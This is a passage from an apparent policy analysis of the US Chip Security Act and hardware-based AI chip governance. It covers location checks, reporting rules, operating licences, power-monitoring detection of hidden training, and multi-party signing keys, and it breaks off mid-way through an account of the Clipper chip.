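The main requirement applies when a covered product leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands within a foreign country. In the Malaysian example, both the original sale and the resale to the Chinese laboratory would count. A chip that stays in the United States would never need a security mechanism, and one already running in a foreign data centre would need it only if the chip moved to another country or changed hands again, although the Commerce Department could still check where it was.

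The 2025 text required each product to have a mechanism that verified its location, using techniques feasible when the law took effect. The mechanism could be physical or built into software, firmware or hardware.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses. The committee's text defines a security mechanism to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved site. A ping-based check or a written statement from the company also qualifies. Such a statement is a legal promise by people, unlike the attestation that a chip signs with its own key. The text requires only one mechanism, and the Commerce Department decides which.

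| | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| What must be reported | Credible information that the chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has been tampered with | A mechanism's failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, including signs of tampering |
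| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for a study of further mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| What happens after the study | Commerce must require any mechanism it finds appropriate, within two years | Commerce may require it, within two years |

Under the committee text, if the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, instead of June 2027 under the earlier deadline. Commerce could take until about December 2030 to require any further mechanisms. Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and has no legal training, considers these delays dangerous but notes that Commerce could act sooner.

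The committee text also has a narrower reporting duty. Suppose the Malaysian firm moves its chips to Thailand without permission. The 2025 text would have required the exporter to report this once it had credible information, because the chips were not at the address in the licence application. The duty in the committee text covers diversion to destinations of concern, so the move might not trigger it if the chips could still be verified as outside China.

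But the committee text is stricter when a chip stops responding. Under the 2025 text, an exporter might have waited to report this, because a lack of response is not obviously "credible information" of anything. Under the committee text, a mechanism's failure to confirm the chip's status triggers a report after a reasonable time for repairs. This is much better suited to detecting smuggling, since a smuggler will usually disconnect the chip.

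### Why the bill relies on reporting

A *kill switch* would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a *geofence* would make the chip stop working outside a permitted area. Either would turn a location check into a form of central approval.

The bill takes the sensing and reporting approach. When a location check fails, the exporter reports it to BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department. BIS can investigate and penalise whoever broke the rules, but the chip keeps running, because verifying its location does not require it to act on the result. The bill does not require a kill switch, as Transformer pointed out after NVIDIA publicly objected to kill switches in 2025.

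The 2025 text left a possible route to central approval. It directed Commerce to study several further methods, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found such a method appropriate, it had to require that method for later exports. A future administration could therefore have introduced a kill switch without new legislation.

A clause forbidding Commerce from requiring kill switches or geofences would close that route and keep the law focused on reporting, whoever ran the department. Foreign customers would have less reason to fear that Washington could switch off their data centres. The drawback is that a smuggled chip would keep working in China even if BIS knew which building it was in.

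The same study was to cover ways to verify workloads, each method's effect on chip performance, and any new security flaws it might introduce. Commerce also had to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. That is the right thing to estimate, because a cheap attack that works at scale would defeat a rule covering hundreds of thousands of chips.

### The sponsors' case

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that the United States needs to be confident that its exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes him describing the bill as part of an AI arms race. FDD Action (2026), a national-security advocacy group, endorsed the bill for similar reasons.

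The Senate text also argues on commercial grounds that if the United States could detect smuggling more reliably, it could relax some export controls and send larger shipments to friendly countries. Commerce would have to report to Congress each year on new mechanisms, including any recommendations for looser rules on chips that have approved mechanisms. The bill could therefore open some markets to chip makers while adding costs in others.

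Huizenga says the bill supports the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The plan, published in July 2025, called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to limit China's access to chips. He doubted that this aim would last. The administration has since allowed H200 sales to China, which gives smugglers less reason to move that model. Newer chips remain restricted, so checks on them still have a purpose.

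### The industry's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, joined the technology lobby group TechNet in asking Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

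The 180-day deadline was a reasonable concern, because major changes to a chip's design typically take two or three years. But location checks may not need a new design. James Petrie told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that a system could be ready in as little as six months. The committee text further weakens the objection about time, because it allows a year and accepts audits, which are an established and tested method.

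The cost of the servers also looks modest. IAPS estimated that each landmark server would cost about $25,000 a year, so 100 to 500 of them would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is roughly the 2025 price of 400 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud service, so the verifier might not need to buy its own.

The official cost estimate does not include what chip makers would pay for the bill's security mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for ten more full-time employees at BIS. It also estimates that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but that mandate covers only requests for information from companies that do not need an export licence. The security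 mechanisms are excluded because, by law, the office does not count conditions attached to export licences as mandates.

NVIDIA seems to worry most about losing customers' trust. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or back doors. Transformer reports that NVIDIA sees tracking and back doors as the same commercial problem, since overseas customers may distrust both. If enough of them switched to Huawei, the United States would lose sales and any ability to monitor those customers' chips. Such a switch depends on Huawei having comparable chips to sell, and in 2025 it was still far behind in quality and quantity.

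Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's limits on chip exports to China. The provision Mills names is the AI Overwatch Act, which is separate from the tracking rules, so the report is weak evidence of how hard the companies fought those rules.

### What NVIDIA reportedly said in private

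In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and an original co-sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of NVIDIA's position in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him during technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

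They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. Still, his account fits NVIDIA's decision later that month to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many cloud companies outside the United States.

If Foster's account is accurate, it undermines the claim that basic tracking may be technically infeasible, but the objections about cost and customers' trust remain. The bill accepts several mechanisms, and it is unclear how demanding a version NVIDIA's representatives had in mind. A company can also add a location check to its software without being able to promise that the check will defeat a skilled smuggler.

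Foster plans to go further. He told the magazine he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, which would be central approval. NVIDIA might take this plan as confirmation that accepting location checks leads to stricter control, although Congress would have to pass a separate law to impose it.

### Safety groups and companies that sell location checks

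The CAIS Action Fund supports the bill and emphasises its flexibility. Rehman supports the aim but thinks the bill gives officials too much choice. For example, it allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it would help enforce current export controls and could later help verify an international treaty. If Commerce started the record only after countries agreed a treaty, it would have to reconstruct years of sales from company files.

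Companies that sell location technology would gain customers from a mandate. Congress should therefore treat their assurances that the technology is ready with the same caution as a chip maker's warnings about cost, and ask both for test results.

### From committee to the defence bill

Huizenga first tried to attach the bill to a larger one in 2025, through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. The bill was still pending in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro over the alleged diversion of servers to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the bill new urgency. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the next week, on 26 March. Ripon Advance gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reports a voice vote.

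In June Huizenga offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It begins by requiring Commerce to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the law takes effect, and to consult the public. This is closer to the feasibility review the industry had requested.

In July, senators prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to their defence bill for the 2027 financial year. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy objected, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026), and the two chambers then had to agree on one text.

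Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which received Cotton's bill in May 2025. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Five days later, the House published the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it takes language from the Chip Security Act. The House could vote that same week, but the Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign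 it before it becomes law.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Such a ban would strengthen the case for tracking, since Chinese buyers would have no lawful way to import those chips.

### Decisions for the Commerce Department

**Surprise inspections.** The committee text requires only "periodic" audits. Rehman points out that these need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them, as the accused in the Supermicro case allegedly did with dummy servers. Because the text does not rule out surprise visits, Commerce could require them in its rules without a change to the law.

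**Missed replies.** Commerce also has to decide how long a "reasonable time" for repairs lasts. A 30-day limit could give a smuggler time to get the chips running in China before anyone had to report them missing, while a one-day limit would send the agency too many reports of ordinary faults. If a million chips produced 1,000 false alarms a week, as in the earlier example, each of the ten new employees at BIS would have 100 a week to check, on top of the licence applications and reports to Congress that the Congressional Budget Office expects them to handle. A sensible rule would set a shorter deadline when many chips disappear at once.

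Data centres without an internet connection could comply through audits, but Commerce would still need to decide which customers may use an audit or a written statement instead of a ping. If every customer could choose, dishonest ones would prefer the written statement, which is the easiest to fake. Commerce could limit written statements to low-risk customers and require sites that declare themselves offline to accept unannounced visits.

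The 2025 text sets no fines of its own and leaves punishment to existing export law. It gives Commerce powers to verify chips, keep records and demand information. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to expose very few additional people and companies to penalties. The rules will therefore have to make reporting worthwhile for exporters, since an exporter that reports a missing chip may lose a customer and draw attention to its own checks. If Commerce penalised exporters for every diverted chip, some would avoid looking closely for diversions. It could instead treat a prompt report as a defence and reserve the heaviest penalties for exporters that hid a diversion.

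## What each approach can enforce, and against whom

The Chip Security Act would bring BIS more reports of missing chips, but BIS could not disable a chip or punish anyone just by receiving a report. In discussing the bill, CSIS asked whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. They can replace part of it, because a chip that needs an operating licence stops working when the licence isn't renewed, without a court order or an inspector's visit.

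### From alarm to penalty

Suppose a reseller secretly sends 1,000 H100s from Malaysia to China, and they stop answering location checks. Several things have to happen before anyone pays a penalty, and each can stall:

1. The exporter notices the missing replies. At this point a smuggled chip looks the same as one with a broken cable.
2. The exporter rules out a fault and reports to BIS. It may be slow to do so, because it could lose a customer.
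3. BIS compares the report with other evidence. Tavenner lists trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. The report may wait in a queue.
4. An official visits the site or obtains the reseller's records. Most AI chips sold abroad are also made abroad, which makes it harder for US officials to step in, so another government may have to help.
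5. Investigators work out who was responsible. Exposing a shell company and adding it to a restricted list can take years, according to CNAS (2024).
6. The United States fines, prosecutes or blacklists the people and companies involved. By then the shell company may have closed, and its owners may live where US courts cannot reach them.

The chips could still be running in China at the end of all this.

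BIS is too small to carry out the middle steps quickly. Transformer reports that the agency has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. A Bloomberg article summarised in CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) examines its staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks. The November 2026 rule adds to the agency's workload because it requires licences for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

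Evidence can still prevent harm if it arrives early. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, that sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Weekly location checks might have exposed the first shipments in time to block the rest. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that the realistic aim of enforcement is to break up large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling is impossible.

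Delay matters more for chips that have already gone. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in 289 days, so an investigation that takes a year leaves time for a training run of that size. If the chips had needed a new licence every 90 days and the authority had refused the first renewal, they would have stopped after about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The authority would still need some reason to suspect the reseller before refusing the renewal, but it would not need proof. Under licensing, the chip stops unless its owner satisfies the authority, whereas under sensing and reporting the chip keeps running while the authority builds a case. Licensing does not punish anyone, though, and the smuggler keeps the money from the sale unless investigators go through the same six steps.

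The choice between central approval and sensing and reporting depends on who the authority is dealing with. A large cloud company has assets to seize and will want to buy more chips next year, so the threat of a penalty may be enough. A front company set up for one purchase has little to lose, so an expiring licence limits the damage more than a penalty would. A state laboratory might be able to defeat the licence check, and it will ignore a foreign fine. Against a state, evidence mainly helps other governments decide whether to stop supplying chips or leave an agreement.

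### How many alarms someone would have to check

Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to check, about 1,900 inspectors would need to be on duty at all times.

This is only an illustration, because a single alarm is very weak evidence of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval based on one alarm runs from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour for the same 100,000 GPUs. The test GPU was also idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours, whereas an operator would keep most of its GPUs busy. Real alarms would also come in groups. If the operator installed new software overnight, thousands of GPUs might raise alarms together, and one phone call could explain them all.

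Stricter thresholds could reduce false alarms. Kimpson tried alarm rules ranging from two suspicious readings out of three to five out of five. Under every rule, the monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training, with at most two false alarms while the GPU was generating answers and at most four while it was idle. There was less room to raise the score at which a reading counts as suspicious, set at 0.629, because one hidden training run scored as low as 0.658.

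**Agreement between GPUs** could cut the number of false alarms much further. Suppose inspectors respond only when at least three of the eight GPUs in a machine raise an alarm in the same minute. If each GPU raises one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the chance that it raises one in a given minute is 1 in 528. There are 56 ways to choose three GPUs from eight, so the chance for the whole machine is about 56 × (1/528)³, or 1 in 2.6 million. The 12,500 machines would then produce about seven false alarms a day instead of 11,400 an hour. This assumes that GPUs raise false alarms independently, which would not hold during a shared software update. An operator could also hide its training by using only two GPUs in each machine, but this would make the training harder to run.

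Kimpson and colleagues used a single meter for a whole data centre and pooled its recordings over time. For each five-minute recording, their test calculates *p*, roughly the share of honest recordings that look at least as suspicious. It converts *p* to a score of 1/(2√*p*) and multiplies the scores together through the day. An ordinary recording with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.71, which lowers the product. A suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, and five in a row multiply the product by 3,125. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Honest recordings score 1 on average, so if they are independent, the chance that they ever set off the alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

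In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, this test raised three false alarms. At that rate, ten meters restarted every day would produce about one false alarm every two months. But evidence takes time to build up. Against the most effective disguise, the test flagged 44% of hidden training runs within an hour and 75% within six hours.

Pooling does not help against benign rhythms that last all day, such as those of bulk text processing or a GPU's power controls. Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing the known benign rhythms for each data centre, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one of them.

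Any remaining alarms need follow-up, starting with the easiest checks. The verifier could ask the operator for an explanation, compare it with maintenance records, and then challenge some of the hashed network traffic. An inspector would visit only if these checks left the alarm unexplained. An alarm alone should not lead to a penalty, because Kimpson's monitor flagged even a run that discarded every update and so trained nothing.

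### When a lawful user's chips stop

Under licensing, a mistake can halt a lawful business before anyone investigates. No government yet requires operating licences for AI chips, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

An expired licence on one chip can affect thousands of others. The chips in a large training run work in step, so losing one can interrupt the job unless the operator has a spare ready. If a job uses 10,000 chips with monthly licences, and each renewal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, the job has nearly a 10% chance of an interruption every month. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a full day's halt would waste $480,000.

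An **outage at the licensing body** would be worse. If 100,000 chips have 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and owners renew at the last moment, a three-day outage would stop about 10,000 chips. It would stop none if every owner renewed a week early. But a smuggler could also renew early, which would keep stolen chips running up to a week longer.

A **faulty update** could stop every chip of one type. The security module that CNAS proposed would force owners to install fixes for security flaws. Owners could no longer leave flaws unpatched, but a bad update would also reach everyone, and rollback protection may prevent a return to the old version. Such mistakes do happen, and NVIDIA has already had to fix one, the counter mentioned earlier that could hang its GPU driver after about 60 days. An authority could limit the damage by requiring makers to release each update to a small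 share of chips several days before the rest.

Slow paperwork may stop customers' machines more often than any technical fault. Today, a backlog at BIS delays sales. If BIS also issued operating licences, a backlog could stop machines already in use. Renewing licences automatically unless an official objected would solve this, but then a smuggled chip would stop only if an understaffed agency noticed it in time. Sensing and reporting has the same weakness.

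A better compromise is to let some work continue without a licence. Under the baseline ruleset that Petrie and colleagues proposed for FlexHEG, a hospital using a few chips could keep working while its application was pending, and only large clusters would stop. RAND's version, which slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed, would help the hospital little.

### Combining the two

Neither approach works well alone. A location check relies on a secret key and firmware that the owner cannot alter, so it needs the same secure boot as a licensing system. A licensing system needs inspectors to find chips whose owners have disabled the licence check.

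One combination is to renew a licence only after a location check. Ansari calls a related idea *region locking*, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify where it is. It could work like this:

1. Shortly before its licence expires, the chip requests a new one.
2. A server near the registered address carries out a ping-based location check.
3. If the chip passes, the authority signs a 30-day licence for it.
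4. If it doesn't, the chip gets a short extension while someone contacts the owner.
5. If the owner cannot explain the failure or pass another check, the extension runs out and the chip stops.

The combined system closes a gap in the earlier Malaysian example, where the firm could apply for licences in its own name and forward them to China, because the chip itself would have to respond from near Malaysia. But the two parts can also fail together. A broken cable could now stop a lawful chip, and a thief who extracted the chip's key could both pass the location check from anywhere and collect licences.

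Whether a failed check should stop a chip depends on how common smuggling is among similar buyers. Suppose the check catches every diverted chip and wrongly fails 1 lawful chip in 1,000. If 10,000 chips are sold through a risky route where smugglers divert a tenth of them, the check flags 1,000 diverted chips and 9 lawful ones, so about 99% of the flagged chips were diverted. If 10,000 chips are sold to established companies and only one is diverted, the check flags that chip and 10 lawful ones, so only about 9% were diverted. Stopping chips automatically makes sense for the risky route, but a person should review failures at established companies before any chip is stopped.

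CNAS's plan follows similar reasoning. It would start with simple licences, delivered by firmware update, for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. CNAS also suggests operating licences as a response to owners who acquired chips illegally or refuse a legally required check. Because such owners would refuse an update that added a licence requirement, every chip would need some form of licence from the start, perhaps lasting a year for owners in good standing and a month for those under investigation.

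Export rules can also reward better security. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes lowering the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries can receive under a licensing exemption. They could still receive up to the original limit of 1,700 if BIS and other agencies had certified the additional chips as highly secure. This would give chip makers a commercial reason to add protected keys and location checks, which seems more likely to produce good engineering than a legal requirement alone.

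### What is ready, and for which chips

Ansari gives each of the 20 mechanisms one or more of four ratings. *Deployable* means working systems or prototypes exist. *Near-term* means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. *R&D* means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and *speculative* means nobody has a clear way to build it. The table groups all 20 mechanisms. Its ratings are Ansari's, while the other columns follow from how each mechanism works.

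| Mechanisms | Rating | AI chips already sold | New AI chips | FPGAs | Chips made outside the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records; refusing cloud customers; customer identity checks | Deployable; identity checks near-term | If rented out | If rented out | If rented out | If the cloud company is covered |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Yes | Yes | Yes, but circuits can change afterwards | With access to the site |
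| Power monitoring; workload classification | Deployable for rough or cooperative use; otherwise near-term | Yes | Yes | Needs separate tests | With access and new tests |
| Export controls; controls on chipmaking supplies | Deployable; full supply controls near-term | On resale | Yes | If listed | Only by limiting production |
| Chip registry | Near-term; trade-data analysis deployable | From old sales records | From the factory | Device only | If makers report |
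| Location checks | Near-term in software; R&D in hardware | If they have a protected key | Yes | If they have a protected key | No |
| Licences for large training runs | Deployable as a legal duty; R&D in hardware | Legal duty | Both | Legal duty | Legal duty, where the law applies |
| Remote attestation; workload checks in a TEE | Near-term for basic attestation; otherwise R&D | Partly | Yes | Outer layer only | No |
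| Proof of training | R&D | With new firmware | Yes | Needs its own design | No |
| On-chip metering; FlexHEG; off-switches; remote disablement | R&D; disablement also politically speculative | Weak firmware versions only | Yes | Fixed parts only | No |
| Limits on links between chips; joint approval by several parties | Speculative; limits outside the chip near-term | Outside the chip only | Yes | Outer layer only | Outside the chip only |

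Most mechanisms that are ready now collect information or rely on officials and companies to act. Those that would let the hardware itself stop a chip still need research. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so unpublished work by chip makers could be further ahead.

Parts of the assessment are also out of date. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. The studies by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson have since begun to report such rates and run such tests, though mostly on single GPUs or small machines.

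The main limit of central approval, shown in the last column, is that a regulator can put a licence check only into chips whose makers cooperate. Power sensors and inspections could cover other chips, but only if their owners let the verifier in. Today the gap in central approval's coverage is fairly small because few companies can make advanced chips. Ansari estimates that the leverage from this concentration could fade between about 2032 and 2036, while the most important on-chip mechanisms need six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Work started in 2026 might therefore finish just as chips from outside the regime became common.

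### Heim's case for caution

Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, supports work on these mechanisms but has warned against expecting too much of them. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025), he told a Washington conference of engineers and policy experts that mechanisms built into chips "are just getting started". He argued that trusting mathematics is sometimes better than trusting people, but that no chip can check whether an AI system is good, because that is not a technical property.

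Ansari summarises more specific objections from papers that Heim co-wrote. A 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". It also notes that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance, which makes AI harder to govern through chips. Another paper concludes that cloud companies cannot yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. A third warns that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench inequalities of power.

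CNAS responds to the doubts about security by proposing to introduce the mechanisms in stages. Governments would first use them where owners have little reason to attack them, pay outsiders to find flaws, and rely on them against determined opponents only after they had survived such tests. O'Gara and colleagues also list open problems, but argue that the potential benefit justifies the research, because hardware-enforced licences could give rival countries confidence that the others were complying. Ansari advises governments to fund the research now but not to pass laws that assume it has already succeeded.

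These replies deal fairly well with the objection that the technology is immature, since testing and money can change that. The verification research that Heim called for in 2025 has also begun to appear. The objection that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do is harder to answer. Ansari notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. If the original run took 10²⁵ operations, a dangerous adaptation might take under 10²³, which 1,000 H100s could do in less than three days. A licence meter or power sensor set to catch runs of 10²⁵ would let the adaptation through, and a limit low enough to catch it would also cover much ordinary research.

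## Who holds the keys, and who checks the regulator

A chip can check whether a signature is valid, but not whether the signer followed the law. If an official refuses a licence, the chips stop whether the reason is good or bad. If a court then orders a renewal, the chips stay off until someone with the key obeys. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) therefore treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority.

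Under sensing and reporting, nobody needs a key that can stop a chip. But the people who receive the data learn about operators' business, and they can wrongly accuse an operator.

### Four possible keyholders

| Keyholder | Why it might suit | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It already signs firmware and can fix flaws quickly | It would have to refuse its own customers, and its home government can put pressure on it |
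| One government | It can investigate buyers, and it answers to its own courts and voters | It could refuse licences for political reasons, and foreign owners have no vote |
| Several governments | None of them can approve anything alone | Disagreements could hold up urgent fixes |
| Independent body | It has no chips to sell and no elections to win | Governments still appoint and fund it, and it may have few powers to investigate |

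Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argues that chip makers probably should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, a maker that refuses a customer gets bad publicity. He would still let makers distribute approved licences from their existing servers, so the regulator would not have to build its own.

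A single government is the simplest choice to hold the keys for export controls, since it already decides who may buy the chips. It is a poor choice for a treaty, because a Chinese laboratory whose chips needed a monthly signature from the US government could lose its computing power in any trade dispute, even if it had broken no rules about AI.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is getting chip makers to take part, and that one multilateral standard would suit them better than several national ones. The second claim seems plausible, because a maker could then ship the same firmware everywhere.

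**Theft** is a risk for every keyholder. Someone who steals a regulator's key can write licences for any chip that accepts that key. In 2022 hackers stole certificates that NVIDIA used to sign Windows software, and criminals signed malware with them. Organisations usually keep their most important keys in a *hardware security module*, a locked device that signs files without revealing the key.

Such a device makes the key hard to copy but does not stop insider abuse. An employee with permission to use the device can use it to sign the wrong file. Petrie warns that an attacker could also recruit someone at the chip maker to plant a back door or produce modified firmware. If that firmware left out the licence check, the regulator's key would no longer matter, however well guarded it was.

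### Signatures from several parties

One defence is to make the chip demand several signatures. Petrie and Aarne's technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), gives a short program for this. The chip stores a list of public keys and a required number of signatures, and does the following:

1. It calculates the hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the first signature and ignores it if the signer is not on the list.
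3. It also ignores the signature if that signer has already counted, so that nobody can vote twice.
4. It checks the signature against the signer's public key and the hash, and adds one to the count if they match.
5. It repeats this for the other signatures and accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches the required number.

Suppose regulators in Washington, Brussels, Tokyo, Delhi and Brasília each hold a key, and the chip requires three signatures on any firmware. If Washington and Tokyo conspire to approve improper firmware, the chip rejects it unless they recruit a third regulator or steal a third key. If Brussels and Delhi refuse to sign a valid update, the other three can still approve it, but a third refusal blocks it.

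If a chip requires *k* signatures out of *n*, then *k* parties can approve a file and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion volume on treaties, gives the number needed to block as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If three of five signatures are required, for example, two parties can't block a file because the other three can still approve it.

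A higher *k* lowers the risk that thieves get enough keys to sign firmware, but raises the risk that too few keyholders are available to sign. In the table below, each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over ten years, and a 5% chance of being unable to sign on any given day.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that absences block a valid approval |
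|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. If all five kept their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw in it could expose every key. Five regulators might also vote the same way if their governments depended on one powerful ally.

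Petrie suggests that each licence could need signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds. With five regulators, a two-thirds rule would require four signatures, so any two regulators could block a licence. The rule covers only licences, and the chip maker alone signs the firmware that checks them, so the firmware would need several signatures too.

#### Different thresholds for different decisions

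Wrongly refusing a licence does the most harm when a lawful owner needs to renew one. *International Security Applications* therefore suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. But any one of them could then keep its own companies' chips running, whatever those companies did.

A group of states could use new restrictions against a rival, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. The treaty volume predicts that major states will insist on a veto for this reason, and its basic design requires every state in a small group to sign each change to the rules. A larger group would protect more countries from abuse, but it would take longer to agree, and the state most willing to accept risks from AI would in effect decide how strict the rules were.

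A veto over updates is dangerous when firmware expires, because a state could secretly find a way to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign the next update. Everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept working. The proposed remedy is to let a majority extend the current firmware's life even if the states cannot agree on a new version.

That remedy creates another way to cheat. A group of states could sign a strict new update in public, secretly extend the old firmware, and keep using it in a few data centres. Chips could attest to the version they run, but a state could claim that some had been lost in transit. The treaty volume therefore suggests keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details.

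*Technical Options* points out that an update can change who approves later updates. In the three-of-five example, three regulators could sign an update that removed the other two and then govern alone. A chip could require all five signatures to change the list of keyholders and only three for a security fix.

#### A public vote behind the signature

*Resourced Authority* would let the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computing power it gets. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency that cannot itself buy computing power. Each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five supporters give 4 each, their strength is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. If one objector gives 36, that side's strength is 6² = 36. The supporters win, although they gave only 20 in total.

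If support is high enough, the agent gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computing until the next vote. A separate safety limit, which no vote can raise, caps the amount.

The mathematics makes it harder for one rich participant to buy the result, but it does not bind the keyholder, who could still sign a licence that voters rejected or withhold one they approved. Chandra and colleagues mention a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent as possible keyholders. If a group held the keys, requiring three of five representatives to sign would at least prevent any one of them from overriding the vote. The proposal also assumes that someone has already checked that every voter is a real and separate person. It excludes uses that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, the uses that most worry supporters of chip governance.

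### The Clipper chip

Dividing control between agencies does not guarantee public trust. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen. Each chip had its own secret key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) says that the government split its copy of each key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury.

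A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a 16-bit checksum.
2. The police recorded the field along with the call, and decrypted it to read the serial number.
3. They gave the serial number to the two agencies, and each returned its part of the chip's key.
4. They combined the parts, used the result to recover the key for the call, and decrypted the conversation.

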